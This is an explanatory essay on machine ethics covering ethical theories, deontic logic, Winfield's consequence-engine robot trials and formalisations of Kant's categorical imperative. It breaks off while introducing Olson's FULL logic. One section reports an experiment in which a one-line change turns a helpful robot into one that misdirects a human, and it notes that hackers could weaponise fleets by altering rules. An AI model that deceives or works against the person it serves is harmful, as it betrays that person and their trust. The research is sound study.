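# Ethical theories and formal practical reasoning as guides to what robots should do

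## What it means to ask what a robot should do

Machine ethics combines computer science and moral philosophy to study how machines ought to treat people and how engineers can build machines that do so. Many of its cases involve robots, because robots drive, lift things and hand out pills. Every working robot has a controller, the program that takes in sensor readings and selects the next action. A warehouse robot, for example, takes the shortest free path. A robot trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, takes whatever action its training has tied to the most reward. Neither method includes a standard for telling morally acceptable actions from unacceptable ones, so somebody has to supply one.

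The everyday word "should" can refer to different standards. When we say a robot vacuum cleaner should turn left because the dirt is on the left, we are talking about efficiency. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, observe that the same action can be legally right and right by the agent's own interests but still morally wrong. They treat law, self-interest and morality as separate domains, each with its own standard. A controller that does its job perfectly may meet one of these standards and fail another.

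An invented case, the refused-dose example, makes the problem concrete. A care robot brings a resident his medicine. He declines it and asks the robot not to tell the staff. The robot can remind him later, in which case there is a 40% chance that he never takes the dose, or it can notify the nurse now, which cuts that chance to 10%. A missed dose carries a 25% chance of a harm rated 8 out of 10. The expected harm of reminding him is therefore 0.40 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.8, and the expected harm of notifying the nurse is 0.10 × 0.25 × 8 = 0.2. (All of these numbers are made up, and no real care home stands behind them.)

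On those figures the robot should call the nurse, but they don't include any harm from overriding the man's wish. If that harm is above 0.6 on the same scale, reminding him scores better. The arithmetic can't determine how large the harm is, or whether a wish for privacy belongs on a scale of harms at all.

### Theories of right action

A normative theory is a general account of what makes actions right or wrong. The three main families are consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) applies all three to an example in which a woman helps an elderly man whom teenagers are harassing on the subway. A consequentialist approves because the pain and humiliation she spared the man outweigh the amusement the teenagers lost. A deontologist approves because she followed a duty to help people in distress, and a virtue ethicist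 approves because she showed benevolence and courage. Since the theories can agree like this, a robot builder's choice among them matters mostly in cases where they disagree. The choice also affects what the robot needs to know. A consequentialist robot needs to know the outcomes of actions, a deontological robot needs to know which rules apply, and a robot based on virtue ethics needs to know something about the agent itself.

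Consequentialism is the view that an action is right if its outcome is at least as good as that of any alternative. Its best-known form, utilitarianism, counts only pleasure and pain in its classic version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides the classic version into eleven claims, most of which a person could accept while rejecting others. A programmer has to take a position on all of them, including whether to total or average people's welfare and whether a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. The standard objection is a case called Transplant. Five patients will die without new organs, and a sixth person, in hospital for routine tests, is a match for all five. A surgeon could save the five by secretly killing him for his organs. If only outcomes matter, the surgeon ought to do it, and most people find that conclusion abominable.

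Most consequentialists offer their principle as a standard for judging decisions, not a method for making them. The standard applies even if the person deciding never calculates with it, just as the laws of physics govern a golf ball although the golfer calculates nothing. Jeremy Bentham, who founded the classic theory, did not expect anyone to work through his calculus before every moral judgement. A robot, however, needs a decision rule, which is a procedure that takes its information and options and returns the action to take or the actions allowed. An engineer who codes the utilitarian principle directly into a controller is using the standard as a decision rule, which the theory itself does not justify. This may still be sensible, since computers calculate quickly, but it needs a separate defence.

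The rule must also use expected outcomes, because the actual ones haven't happened yet. The encyclopedia's example is Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly if we judge her by the actual consequences, but not if we judge her by those she could reasonably expect.

Deontology is the view that duties require some actions and forbid others, whatever the total outcome. Kant's ethics is the most famous example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes familiar versions in which an agent may not break a norm even to prevent several other people from breaking the same norm. Deontologists usually also permit a person to sometimes do less than the best available thing. In the refused-dose example, a strict duty to keep confidences forbids the call to the nurse, regardless of the figure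 of 0.8. Such rules are harder to program than they look. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, a machine follows its rules strictly, so every exception has to go into the rule, which becomes extremely long, and the rules can still conflict.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) built a deontological theory around such conflicts. Its central notion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) rates as the most innovative part of his theory, is the prima facie duty: a duty that holds unless a weightier one overrides it in the situation. He listed seven:

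- fidelity (keeping promises)
- reparation for harm one has done
- gratitude
- justice
- beneficence (helping others)
- non-maleficence (not harming them)
- self-improvement

Ross did not treat the list as final. 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties* (2023) notes that he later folded justice and self-improvement into beneficence, leaving five duties, and that the list is meant to show that there is more than one basic duty. The teaching summary in California State University, Sacramento's *Ethical Intuitionism (Ross)* gives the instruction to produce the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness when duties conflict. Ross supplied no weights for calculating that balance, although engineers have found the instruction attractive because it sounds like a calculation.

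Virtue ethics starts from character. It holds that an action is good if it manifests virtues such as courage or benevolence, or if it fits the dispositions of a virtuous person. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 ethical machines and found that their builders seldom used virtue ethics. It is doubtful that a machine has a character. Even in a person, a series of brave-looking actions doesn't establish courage unless they were done for the right reasons.

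### From considerations to an action

The other starting point is practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do rather than what to believe. *Practical Reason* (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024) describes practical reason as the general human capacity for resolving, through reflection, what one is to do. Estimating how likely the resident is to skip his dose is theoretical reasoning, which weighs evidence and ends in a belief. Working out whether to call the nurse is practical reasoning, which weighs reasons for action and ends in something that moves the agent to act.

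Philosophers disagree about where practical reasoning ends. Some say it ends in a judgement about what one ought to do, while others say it continues to an intention or to the action itself. People can reach the judgement and not act on it, as when someone thinks she ought to get back to her conference paper but reads a mystery novel for another hour. A robot can have a similar gap if one program returns the verdict "notify" but the controller has no instruction to act on it.

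Several formal versions of practical reasoning exist, and robot builders draw on all of them. The oldest in common use is expected utility. The designer assigns each possible outcome a probability and a utility, a number for how good it is. The expected utility of an action *a* is then the sum over outcomes *o*:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent takes the action with the highest total. The sums in the refused-dose example are of this kind, with harm as negative utility.

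Deontic logic works with permissions and duties instead of quantities. It adds three operators to ordinary logic: O for obligatory, P for permitted and F for forbidden. Each can be defined in terms of the others. F(*a*) means O(not-*a*), and P(*a*) means not-F(*a*). In standard systems every obligatory action is permitted, so O(*a*) and F(*a*) contradict each other.

Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, give a simplified scheme that puts this next to optimisation. A norm takes a state *s* and an action *a* and labels the pair forbidden, permitted or obligatory. Taken together, the norms mark out an acceptable region, AR. Inside that region the agent picks the action with the highest value *v*:

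*a*\*(*s*) = arg max *v*(*s*, *a*), subject to (*s*, *a*) ∈ AR

An agent with no constraints is purely consequentialist. If *v* is zero everywhere, the agent is purely deontic, and any acceptable action will do. The default for actions the rules don't mention strongly affects what a robot may do in a situation nobody foresaw. If everything not forbidden is acceptable, the robot can do anything, but if only explicitly permitted or obligatory actions are acceptable, it may have no acceptable action.

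Norms can also leave the region empty. Suppose the care home forbids its robot to disclose what residents ask it to keep private, and also requires it to report every refused dose at once. Notifying the nurse breaks the first rule, and only reminding the man breaks the second. Sileno and Zurek treat an empty region as an unresolved conflict, and deciding which rule to set aside then requires something outside the rules, such as an order of priority or a comparison of the values at stake.

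A BDI agent is a program that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. A defeasible rule holds unless a stated exception or a stronger rule applies, for example "keep a resident's confidence, unless silence puts him in serious danger". Default logic is one way to write such rules. *Engineering Moral Machines*, a report by Fisher, List and colleagues on a 2016 seminar of philosophers and computer scientists, mentions that John Horty uses a version of default logic to represent both legal and moral reasoning.

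These tools all derive an action from considerations somebody has already supplied. A normative theory explains why an action is right, and may not include a method for choosing one. Fisher and colleagues also note that many of the leading logics can accommodate several competing moral theories, so picking a logic does not settle what the robot will count as wrong. Expected utility is less neutral, because ranking actions by their outcomes already leans towards consequentialism. One can fit other theories into the same format by counting "a promise was broken" as a consequence. The seminar's participants accepted that this works up to a point, but thought that if "consequence" covers every feature of the context, the translation becomes trivial and no longer helps anyone write a program.

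### Reasons and verdicts

Writing on robots often uses the word "values" for several different kinds of moral terms. Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish them using metanormative theory, the part of philosophy that studies what normative terms mean and how they relate. *Deontic* terms, such as required, forbidden, permissible, right and wrong, classify actions and don't come in degrees. *Evaluative* terms, such as good, bad and better, are matters of degree and allow for a neutral middle. *Reason-based* terms pick out facts that count for or against an action. For example, the fact that people are dying is a reason to give money to Doctors Without Borders, but the fact that most of the doctors have brown eyes is not.

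A fourth class, fittingness, concerns the agent's response. Someone who donates because of the doctors' eye colour has done what there was reason to do but still has not, as philosophers put it, got things right.

In the refused-dose example, "the robot must notify the nurse" is a deontic claim, "notifying carries less expected harm" is an evaluative claim, and "he asked for privacy" states a reason. A program that has computed the evaluative claim can derive the deontic one only with a further premise, such as that the robot ought always to do what carries the least expected harm. That premise is itself a simple moral theory.

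Knoks and Slavkovik also distinguish *contributory* considerations from *overall* verdicts. A contributory consideration bears on the assessment without settling it, while an overall verdict reflects every relevant feature of the situation. In their example, someone must choose between keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner and saving a drowning child. The child's danger outweighs the promise, so saving the child is right overall. But the promise is still a reason to go to dinner, which explains why an apology to the friend seems called for afterwards. A robot that stores only the verdict loses track of such outweighed reasons. If the care robot does call the nurse, the resident's request still counts as a reason and might affect how much the robot discloses, or whether it tells him what it has done.

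The distinction also makes the contrast between theories and reasoning more exact. A person who is asked why it is right overall to donate can point to the contributory fact that people are dying. If she is then asked why that fact is a reason, she has to appeal to a theory, citing bad consequences if she is a utilitarian or respect for dignity if she is a Kantian. Two people can therefore cite the same fact and disagree about why it is a reason. Formal reasoning can handle the step from reasons to verdict, but the moral content comes from the earlier step, from theory to reasons.

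Franz Dietrich and Christian List have expressed a similar idea mathematically, in work that Fisher and colleagues summarise. They begin with a function that takes any set of available options and returns the permissible ones. For a large class of moral theories, that function can be reproduced from a list of which properties of the options matter in each context and a ranking of sets of those properties. The properties need not be outcomes, and can include "breaks a rule that applies here". Different theories can still permit the same actions, and the seminar left open whether a machine has to get only the actions right or the explanation too. Some critics go further and doubt that robots need a moral theory at all.

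### Kinds of machine, and two ways to build them

Not every machine with moral effects does any moral reasoning. The philosopher James Moor drew up the classification that most of the field uses, and Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, gives examples of its four kinds:

- *Ethical impact agents* have good or bad effects, whether or not anyone intended them. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar reduced the demand for slave boys to ride the camels.
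- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine gives out the right amount of money, and an aircraft has a device that warns the pilot of the ground.
- *Explicit ethical agents* identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and work out what to do when principles conflict.
- *Full ethical agents* do this too and also have consciousness, intentionality (mental states that are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

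A pill dispenser that won't release a double dose is an implicit ethical agent, while a care robot that weighs the resident's request against the risk to his health would be an explicit one. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, and the survey *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) has the same focus. The categories are rough. Moor allowed that the difference between implicit and explicit may sometimes be only a matter of degree, and Tolmeijer and colleagues object that he never defines "agent", which makes it debatable whether an autopilot is one.

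Moor also distinguished being competent to make a decision from being the right one to make it. A person could justifiably want to choose her own next meal even if a robot would choose it very well. He thought the case for handing over a decision was stronger where people had done badly, as in the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina. The distinction is central to the refused-dose example. Even if the robot predicts the harm better than the resident does, it doesn't follow that the robot or the nurse should make the decision about his medicine.

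Design methods are usually divided into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down designer writes principles or rules for the program to apply to cases. A bottom-up designer gives the program many examples with the right answers, from which it learns the pattern. In the refused-dose example, a top-down designer would draft a privacy rule and its exceptions, while a bottom-up designer would collect earlier refusals together with verdicts on what the carer should have done.

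Top-down systems are easier to predict, and they allow formal verification, a computer proof that a program or model satisfies a stated property in every case the model covers. However, their rules are hard to write. Fisher and colleagues judged that nobody had completely formalised common-sense morality, and any translation of loose human knowledge into exact rules can lose or distort some of it. Bottom-up systems don't need a finished theory, but they need a body of examples that people accept as correct, on matters where even moral philosophers disagree. The program may learn the wrong rule from these examples, and it may be unable to explain its choices afterwards. Hybrid designs combine the two approaches, for instance by fixing a list of duties in advance and learning their weights.

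Three questions apply to any of these machines. The first is who supplies the moral content. In the refused-dose example, rating the harm at 8 was a moral decision, and so was leaving the cost of overriding a wish blank. The second is what the robot must perceive or predict. It needs a source for the 40% and 10% figures, and a way to recognize that the man was asking for secrecy and not joking. The third is how the design settles conflicts, whether by adding up numbers, following a fixed order of priority, applying exceptions written in advance or handing the matter to a person.

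The last question is how anyone tested the result. Moor proposed comparing a robot's decisions with human judgements about what it should do, but thought it better to ask the robot for its justifications and assess those. Zhong and colleagues separate formal methods of evaluation from empirical ones, which establish different things. A formal proof can show that a robot will always follow its rule about confidences, but not whether a care home should have that rule.

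## A robot that simulates outcomes and picks the least harmful

A robot that chooses by consequences must predict what its actions will lead to. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a simulator of itself, its surroundings and the other robots nearby, which they called a consequence engine. The engine simulates each available action, scores the results for danger and passes the scores to the robot's ordinary controller. It is an early example of an ethical layer, a separate component that checks, ranks or replaces the actions a controller proposes. The robot can still drive with the engine switched off. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026) lists the design among the forerunners of current supervisory systems, some of which combine learned estimates of risk with explicit rules about obligations.

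### A rule with two branches

Winfield and colleagues introduced their rule with an imagined scene in which a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and a nearby robot has four possible actions. For each action, the engine scores the danger to the person and the danger to the robot from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with a low-speed collision at 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
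|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, human falls |

The decision rule has two branches:

- If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, output the safe actions.
- Otherwise, output the action or actions with the least dangerous outcome for the human.

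The human's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the second branch applies, and "ahead right" has the lowest score. The robot drives into the person to stop her falling. Two other actions would have kept the robot perfectly safe, but the second branch does not use the robot's own scores.

Winfield and colleagues noted that this closely matches Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. They did not claim that an ethicist would consider the robot ethical in any formal sense.

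Taken literally, the rule allows the robot to drive into the hole even when doing so protects no one. Suppose the person is standing still, safely to the robot's right. Her scores are 0, 0, 4 and 0, because only a collision could hurt her. The scores still differ, so the second branch applies again and outputs all three actions that score 0, including the one that sends the robot into the hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) avoids this with a later version of the rule, built so that a computer could check it by proof. This version keeps the actions that are best for humans, then picks from those the ones that are best for the robot.

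Dennis and colleagues also explain that the 2014 robot scored each action by a weighted sum instead of running the two-branch rule as written. The sum covered progress towards the robot's goal, danger to the robot, danger to the "humans" and closeness to them. The programmers chose the weights so that serious danger to a human would outweigh everything else. The trials are therefore only indirect evidence about the rule.

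### Three trials

The robots were e-pucks, a small research model, and one of them, H, stood in for the human. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole, a 60 cm square that existed only in software. Overhead cameras tracked the robots' positions, and the simulator ran on a laptop linked to the other robot by WiFi.

The engine began a new round of simulations every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate about 300 seconds in each round. Winfield and colleagues had it simulate 10 seconds for each candidate action, so it could test about 30 actions per round. Each action was a move to one point on a grid around the hole and the goal.

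In the first trial, the robot was alone and had to reach a goal on the far side of the hole. It avoided the hole every time. In the second, H drove straight at the hole. The robot left its route and moved into H's path, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned H away in every run. The engine used a crude model of H, in which H kept moving in a straight line at constant speed. Frequently restarting the simulation compensated for this, because each new simulation began from H's real position and the error shrank as the robot approached.

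The third trial added another stand-in, H2, with both stand-ins the same distance from the hole. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of them in about 58% and both in 9%. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, reports that the robot saved only one in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

In the 14 failures, the robot had time to save one stand-in but reached neither. The videos showed it starting towards one, then turning towards the other almost at once, and losing too much time to reach either. Winfield calls this dithering. The controller kept no record of its previous choice and gave no extra weight to a rescue already under way. The restarts that corrected the robot's predictions in the second trial also allowed it to abandon its target in the third.

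Noise helped because it broke the symmetry. The robots never started from exactly the same positions or at exactly the same moment, so in some runs the engine predicted danger for one stand-in before the other. The robot went after that one, which made the situation the same as in the second trial. In three runs it then had just enough time to reach the other. The 58% therefore partly reflects how uneven the starts were. It is also a rough figure, because 33 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 41% to 73%.

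Winfield and colleagues chose not to add a tie-break because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide alone between a child and an adult, but it is weaker here, where the two stand-ins were interchangeable and saving either was better than saving neither. A coin toss would have been enough, as long as the robot stuck to the result, since a new toss every half second would produce more dithering. A reader of Winfield's post quoted a passage from Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* in which robots break ties this way.

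A later humanoid version included some protection against switching. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017), the ethical layer overrides the controller only when the best action scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best, so small fluctuations do not change the robot's course. However, if two rescues score exactly the same, the layer would not order either.

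No tie-break removes the problem completely. Lamport and Palais (2017), in *On the Glitch Phenomenon*, show that if a device makes a discrete choice from a continuous range of inputs, and its behaviour is continuous in a precise mathematical sense, some inputs will make it take arbitrarily long to decide. Allowing an arbitrary choice only adds another possible outcome, with its own borderline cases. Noise makes it impossible to predict which inputs will cause a delay, but it does not rule out delays. For a rescue robot, this is a remote concern compared with the 14 failures in 33 trials, most of which a simple rule for sticking with a target would prevent.

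### How far this is consequentialism

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read the 2014 paper and thought the robot could count as ethical in a limited sense. Almost any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, even if we can't say it chooses the right action all things considered. But the two-branch rule also handles consequences differently from consequentialism proper.

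The two-branch rule puts the human's safety first instead of adding up the harms to both parties. In the table, the total danger is 10 for "ahead left", 20 for "ahead", 8 for "ahead right" and 10 for standing still, so a robot that minimised the total would also choose the collision. If a collision rated 6 for each party, its total would be 12, and that robot would let the person fall. The two-branch rule would still choose the collision, because 6 is less than 10 for the human. Few people would want damage to a robot to count equally with a person's injuries, so here strict priority looks better than the sum. But it can also be too strict. Dennis and colleagues mention a robot that could escape destruction by moving slightly too close to a person, which strict priority forbids.

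The rule was written for one person, so it is ambiguous when several are in danger. The natural reading is to choose the action that minimizes the danger to whoever is worst off under it. If the robot has time to save only one stand-in in the third trial, the other falls and scores 10. If it saves nobody, the worst score is also 10. All the actions tie, and the first branch sends the robot on to its goal. Because only the worst-off person's score counts, one death ranks the same as two. Adding the scores would distinguish them, since one rescue by collision gives 4 + 10 = 14 and no rescue gives 20. The two possible rescues would still tie at 14.

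Adding has its own surprises. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, a preprint of the humanoid paper, put two stand-ins on course for two dangerous places and added up their safety scores. The robot went to save the one furthest from danger, which its makers had not foreseen and thought could be regarded as unethical. Each score rose with a person's predicted final distance *d* from the danger, in metres:

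*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

Suppose the robot can stop the slower person 1 m from danger or the faster one at 0.4 m (invented distances), and the other person ends up at 0 m. Stopping the slower person scores 0.999 + 0.076 = 1.075, and stopping the faster one scores 0.818 + 0.076 = 0.894. The first score is higher because the slower person ends up further from danger. The sensible plan is to stop the faster one first and then go back for the other, but the robot scored only one action at a time.

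The 2014 rule also uses no probabilities. The engine makes a single prediction for each action and treats it as certain, whereas an expected-utility calculation would weight each outcome by its probability. Suppose the person would fall with probability *p* if the robot stood still. Leaving aside damage to the robot, standing still has an expected danger of 10*p*, against a certain 4 for the collision, so an expected-utility robot would collide only if *p* were above 0.4. Its choice would also be more sensitive to the danger scale. If a collision rated 9 instead of 4, the two-branch rule would make the same choice, but the expected-utility robot would collide only if *p* were above 0.9.

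Full expected-utility maximisation would let the robot respond to how likely a fall is and how many people are in danger, but it would demand much more from the designer, starting with a measure of good. A measure based only on physical danger leaves out freedom, knowledge and friendship, which many consequentialists value for their own sake. The measure must also compare how outcomes affect different people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on consequentialism, Jones wants something done and Smith wants it not done. Asking each of them what they would choose does not show whose preference is stronger. Engineers often count risk against a vehicle's possible actions and use reward as the measure of good in learning robots, but somebody still has to decide what to include in the risk or the reward.

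The designer must also choose how far ahead the robot looks, and computing time limits the choice. If the robot can simulate 300 seconds in total, it can test 30 actions for 10 seconds each, but only 5 for 60 seconds each. Running each 10-second simulation ten times, with small variations to estimate probabilities, reduces the 30 actions to 3. With 30 possible actions at each step, there are 900 two-step plans. Faster computers help, but each further step multiplies the number of plans by 30.

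Vanderelst and Winfield accept that modelling people may be the most challenging part of the design. Their 2017 humanoid's model of a human consisted of four assumptions: she walks straight to her goal, is less safe the closer she gets to the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot, and prefers the robot to follow her orders. These assumptions suited the experiment because the human was played by another robot, programmed to behave that way. Vanderelst and Winfield hope that a robot with a narrow job can manage with a narrow model. A simulator also helps only if the robot uses it. The 2014 engine ran automatically, but the AI agents in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) could choose whether to simulate a robot arm's actions before carrying them out, and they failed to make good use of the option.

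### The same engine with a different goal

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, tested what happens when a robot's predictions stay the same but its goal changes. They staged a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two floor positions served as buttons, one right and one wrong. A red humanoid robot played the human and walked toward one of them without knowing which was right. A blue robot knew the right button and had five options: do nothing, walk to either button, or point to either button.

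About once a second, the blue robot worked out which button the red one was approaching and simulated each option. It then scored the final positions of both robots by their distance from the wrong button, using the same formula as before. Call the red robot's score *q*(human) and the blue robot's own score *q*(robot). One line of code determined which score counted:

- *Helpful:* *q* = *q*(human)
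- *Competitive:* *q* = *q*(robot)
- *Aggressive:* *q* = −*q*(human)

The helpful robot waved and pointed when the player headed for the wrong button, and otherwise left her alone. The competitive robot always went to the right button, and blocked her if she was going there too. The aggressive robot pointed her to the wrong button if she was heading for the right one, and did nothing if she was already heading for the wrong one.

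Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", and it didn't really need an experiment. There were few trials, and the simulated player was programmed to believe whatever the robot pointed at. But the demonstration makes clear that prediction is morally neutral, since a program that can predict which action will help someone can also predict which will hurt her. A consequentialist theory isn't necessarily a decent one, either. The competitive robot is an egoist that judges actions entirely by their outcomes, and according to the encyclopedia, even the view that an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas is consequentialist on a broad definition. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021) describes other uses of the engine, including robots that imitate each other's goals and robots that tell each other stories by speaking simulated actions aloud.

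The implications for design are less clear, and Vanderelst and Winfield changed their minds about them. Their preprint with the same title (2016) still advocated ethical robots and asked for laws to prevent misuse. By 2018 they seriously doubted that safety-critical machines such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions. They worried about dishonest manufacturers, settings that users could change and, above all, hackers, who could turn a whole fleet into weapons by altering only a few rules. This is a good reason to protect the line that defines *q*, but a weaker reason to leave the ethics out, because a driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will go anyway, and an attacker could misuse those predictions too.

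### The refused dose

In the refused-dose example, the robot can remind the resident later or notify the nurse now. His chance of coming to harm is 0.40 × 0.25 = 10% if the robot reminds him and 0.10 × 0.25 = 2.5% if it notifies the nurse. Despite this fourfold difference in risk, the two-branch rule can't separate the actions if the engine predicts only one outcome for each. If the engine predicts the most likely outcome, he is safe either way, and if it predicts the worst one, he faces a danger of 8 either way.

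Using expected harm as the danger score fixes this. The second branch then picks notifying the nurse, which scores 0.2 against 0.8, but only because it assigns no harm to overriding his request for privacy. As before, it picks notifying only if that harm is less than 0.6. At exactly 0.6 the rule outputs both actions, as in the third trial.

In their 2016 preprint on the humanoid, Vanderelst and Winfield are optimistic about a similar case. Their robot would keep reminding a patient as long as the predicted benefit of the medicine, or the harm of missing it, stayed above a threshold. A health worker or a database would supply the predictions. That seems feasible, but somebody must set the threshold, and setting it means deciding how much a patient's refusal counts. Dennis and colleagues are more cautious. Their version of the engine treats an outcome as equally bad in every context, and they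 expect that to be too simple for robots in the home, where the robot must weigh privacy against reporting.

How far ahead the robot simulates matters here too. A resident who learns that the robot told the nurse may hide his next refusal, and the resulting harm could come weeks later. A 10-second simulation would miss that harm, and the figure of 0.2 also leaves it out.

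## Kant's universal law as a test run by a logic program

Unlike Winfield's consequence engine, which evaluates each action by its predicted result, Immanuel Kant's ethics evaluates the principle a person acts on. Kant called this principle a maxim, and it includes both the action and its purpose. He called the basic requirement of morality the categorical imperative and formulated it in several ways. The best known is the Formula of Universal Law, which requires people to act only on maxims they can also will as laws for everyone. In Kant's example, a man who needs money considers borrowing it with a promise to repay that he knows he won't keep. If everyone in need did the same, lenders wouldn't believe such promises and he would get no loan.

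The formula appeals to programmers because it doesn't list any forbidden acts. To apply it, a program would need a maxim, some facts about the world and a way to find contradictions, but nobody would have to enter rules such as "do not lie" in advance.

### Three readings of "contradiction"

Kant held that an immoral maxim leads to a contradiction when someone wills it as a universal law, but his texts support more than one account of what contradicts what. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, separates three:

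- *Logical:* if everyone acted on the maxim, the action would become inconceivable. Repayment promises would die out, so nobody could make a false one.
- *Teleological:* the maxim conflicts with a natural purpose, or with a harmonious system of purposes. Promising exists to create trust, and universal lying defeats that.
- *Practical:* the action would no longer achieve the agent's own purpose. The borrower would not get his money.

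All three readings prohibit the false promise, but they differ over violence. Korsgaard imagines a mother who kills children who cry a lot at night, so that she can sleep. Promising is a convention and can die out, but killing depends only on the laws of nature, so a world where every mother does this is conceivable. The logical reading therefore does not prohibit it. The teleological reading works only if the mother cares about nature's purposes, and she may not. Singh (2022) explains in *Automated Kantian Ethics* that the practical reading does prohibit the killing, because the mother must be alive to sleep, and in that world her own mother might have killed her in infancy.

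Korsgaard defends the practical reading, partly because it fits Kant's account of willing. To will an end is to regard yourself as its cause, so willing an end includes willing the means. Someone who makes a false promise to get money wills that the promise will get him the money, but he also wills a world in which it can't.

Kant also distinguished two ways a maxim can fail the test. There is a *contradiction in conception* if the maxim can't serve as a universal law, and a *contradiction in the will* if it could serve as one but nobody could consistently will it. He tied the first to strict duties and the second to broader ones, such as helping others.

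### Earlier attempts to formalise Kant

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways a machine might apply the imperative. It could deduce actions from facts and check only for consistency. It could use commonsense reasoning in a non-monotonic logic, where new information can overturn a conclusion. Or it could treat deliberation like belief revision, the process of adjusting a set of beliefs to keep them coherent. *Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that a bare consistency test may be vacuous, because it might forbid only obviously contradictory maxims. Adding "buttressing" rules would help, but those rules might then account for most of the verdicts.

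Powers did not work out any of these proposals in detail. Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, produced a working program, but for a different formulation, the Formula of Humanity: never treat a person merely as a means, but always also as an end. The user lists the available actions, their consequences and goals, and whom each of these affects, for better or worse. The program then applies two definitions:

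- An action treats a person *as an end* if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her.
- An action treats a person *as a means* if something that affects her helps to bring about a goal. A wider version counts anyone whom a direct consequence of the action affects.

An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also someone it treats as an end. The narrow version of this rule permits diverting a runaway tram from five people towards one man, because his death does nothing to save the five, but the wide version does not permit it.

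The definitions can be strict. In one example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice thrilled. Everybody gains, yet the program classifies the gift as impermissible because Alice's happiness is not among Bob's goals. Adding it to his goals makes the gift permissible. Likewise, a taxi passenger must have the driver's earnings among her goals for the ride to be permissible. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge how demanding this requirement is, but a robot may meet it too easily, since a programmer can make a forbidden action permissible by adding another goal.

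The program also permits Bob to let Alice drown, because he isn't using her if he walks away. Lindner and Bentzen therefore added a second principle: among permissible actions, choose one whose goals benefit the most people. They found no good way to represent Kant's duty to develop one's talents.

Singh formalised the universal law itself in Isabelle, a program that finds and checks proofs. A maxim in her system consists of circumstances, an act and a goal. The law prohibits a maxim that would stop being effective if everyone willed it. It separates lies from jokes with one factual premise, that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody will believe it. A lie achieves its goal only if someone believes it, so universal lying defeats that goal, but a joke can still amuse people who don't believe it.

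Singh based eight tests on the philosophical literature, including one that requires that obligations never contradict each other. Her version passed all eight, while Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passed two and the underlying logic alone passed none. Her perfect score is less impressive than it looks because she checked her version against the tests while developing it.

One of Singh's definitions also has a consequence she can't have wanted. It is meant to exclude maxims whose circumstances already contain the act, such as "when I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast". As printed, a maxim with circumstances C, act A and goal G is well-formed for a person *s* if both ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(*s*)) hold at every possible world. If the arrow is read as logic's ordinary "if … then", the second formula is true only where the circumstances hold and *s* does not do the act. So nobody ever acts on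 a well-formed maxim. Since it is then never true that everyone wills the maxim, the condition "if everyone wills it, it is ineffective" is trivially true, and the rule prohibits it. This would forbid jokes as well as lies. If Isabelle also proves that jokes are permissible, the premises contradict each other, and it can prove anything from them. Requiring only that the circumstances don't guarantee the act in *every* world looks like a small repair, but Singh's proofs would have to be run again.

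Singh's treatment of the murderer at the door raises a similar doubt. A murderer asks where his victim is, and Korsgaard argues that lying to him is permissible because he is concealing his own intentions. Singh's code includes assumptions about who believes whom to capture this argument, but the program reaches Korsgaard's verdict without them. According to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use these assumptions because they are too weak to generate a prohibition.

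### How FULL works

Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, presents the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, or FULL. It also uses the practical reading, but it represents causes explicitly, which Olson thinks captures effectiveness better than Singh's version does. Its basic expressions are:

- Does(*a*, *b*): agent *a* does action *b*.
- Causes(φ, ψ): doing φ brings about ψ.
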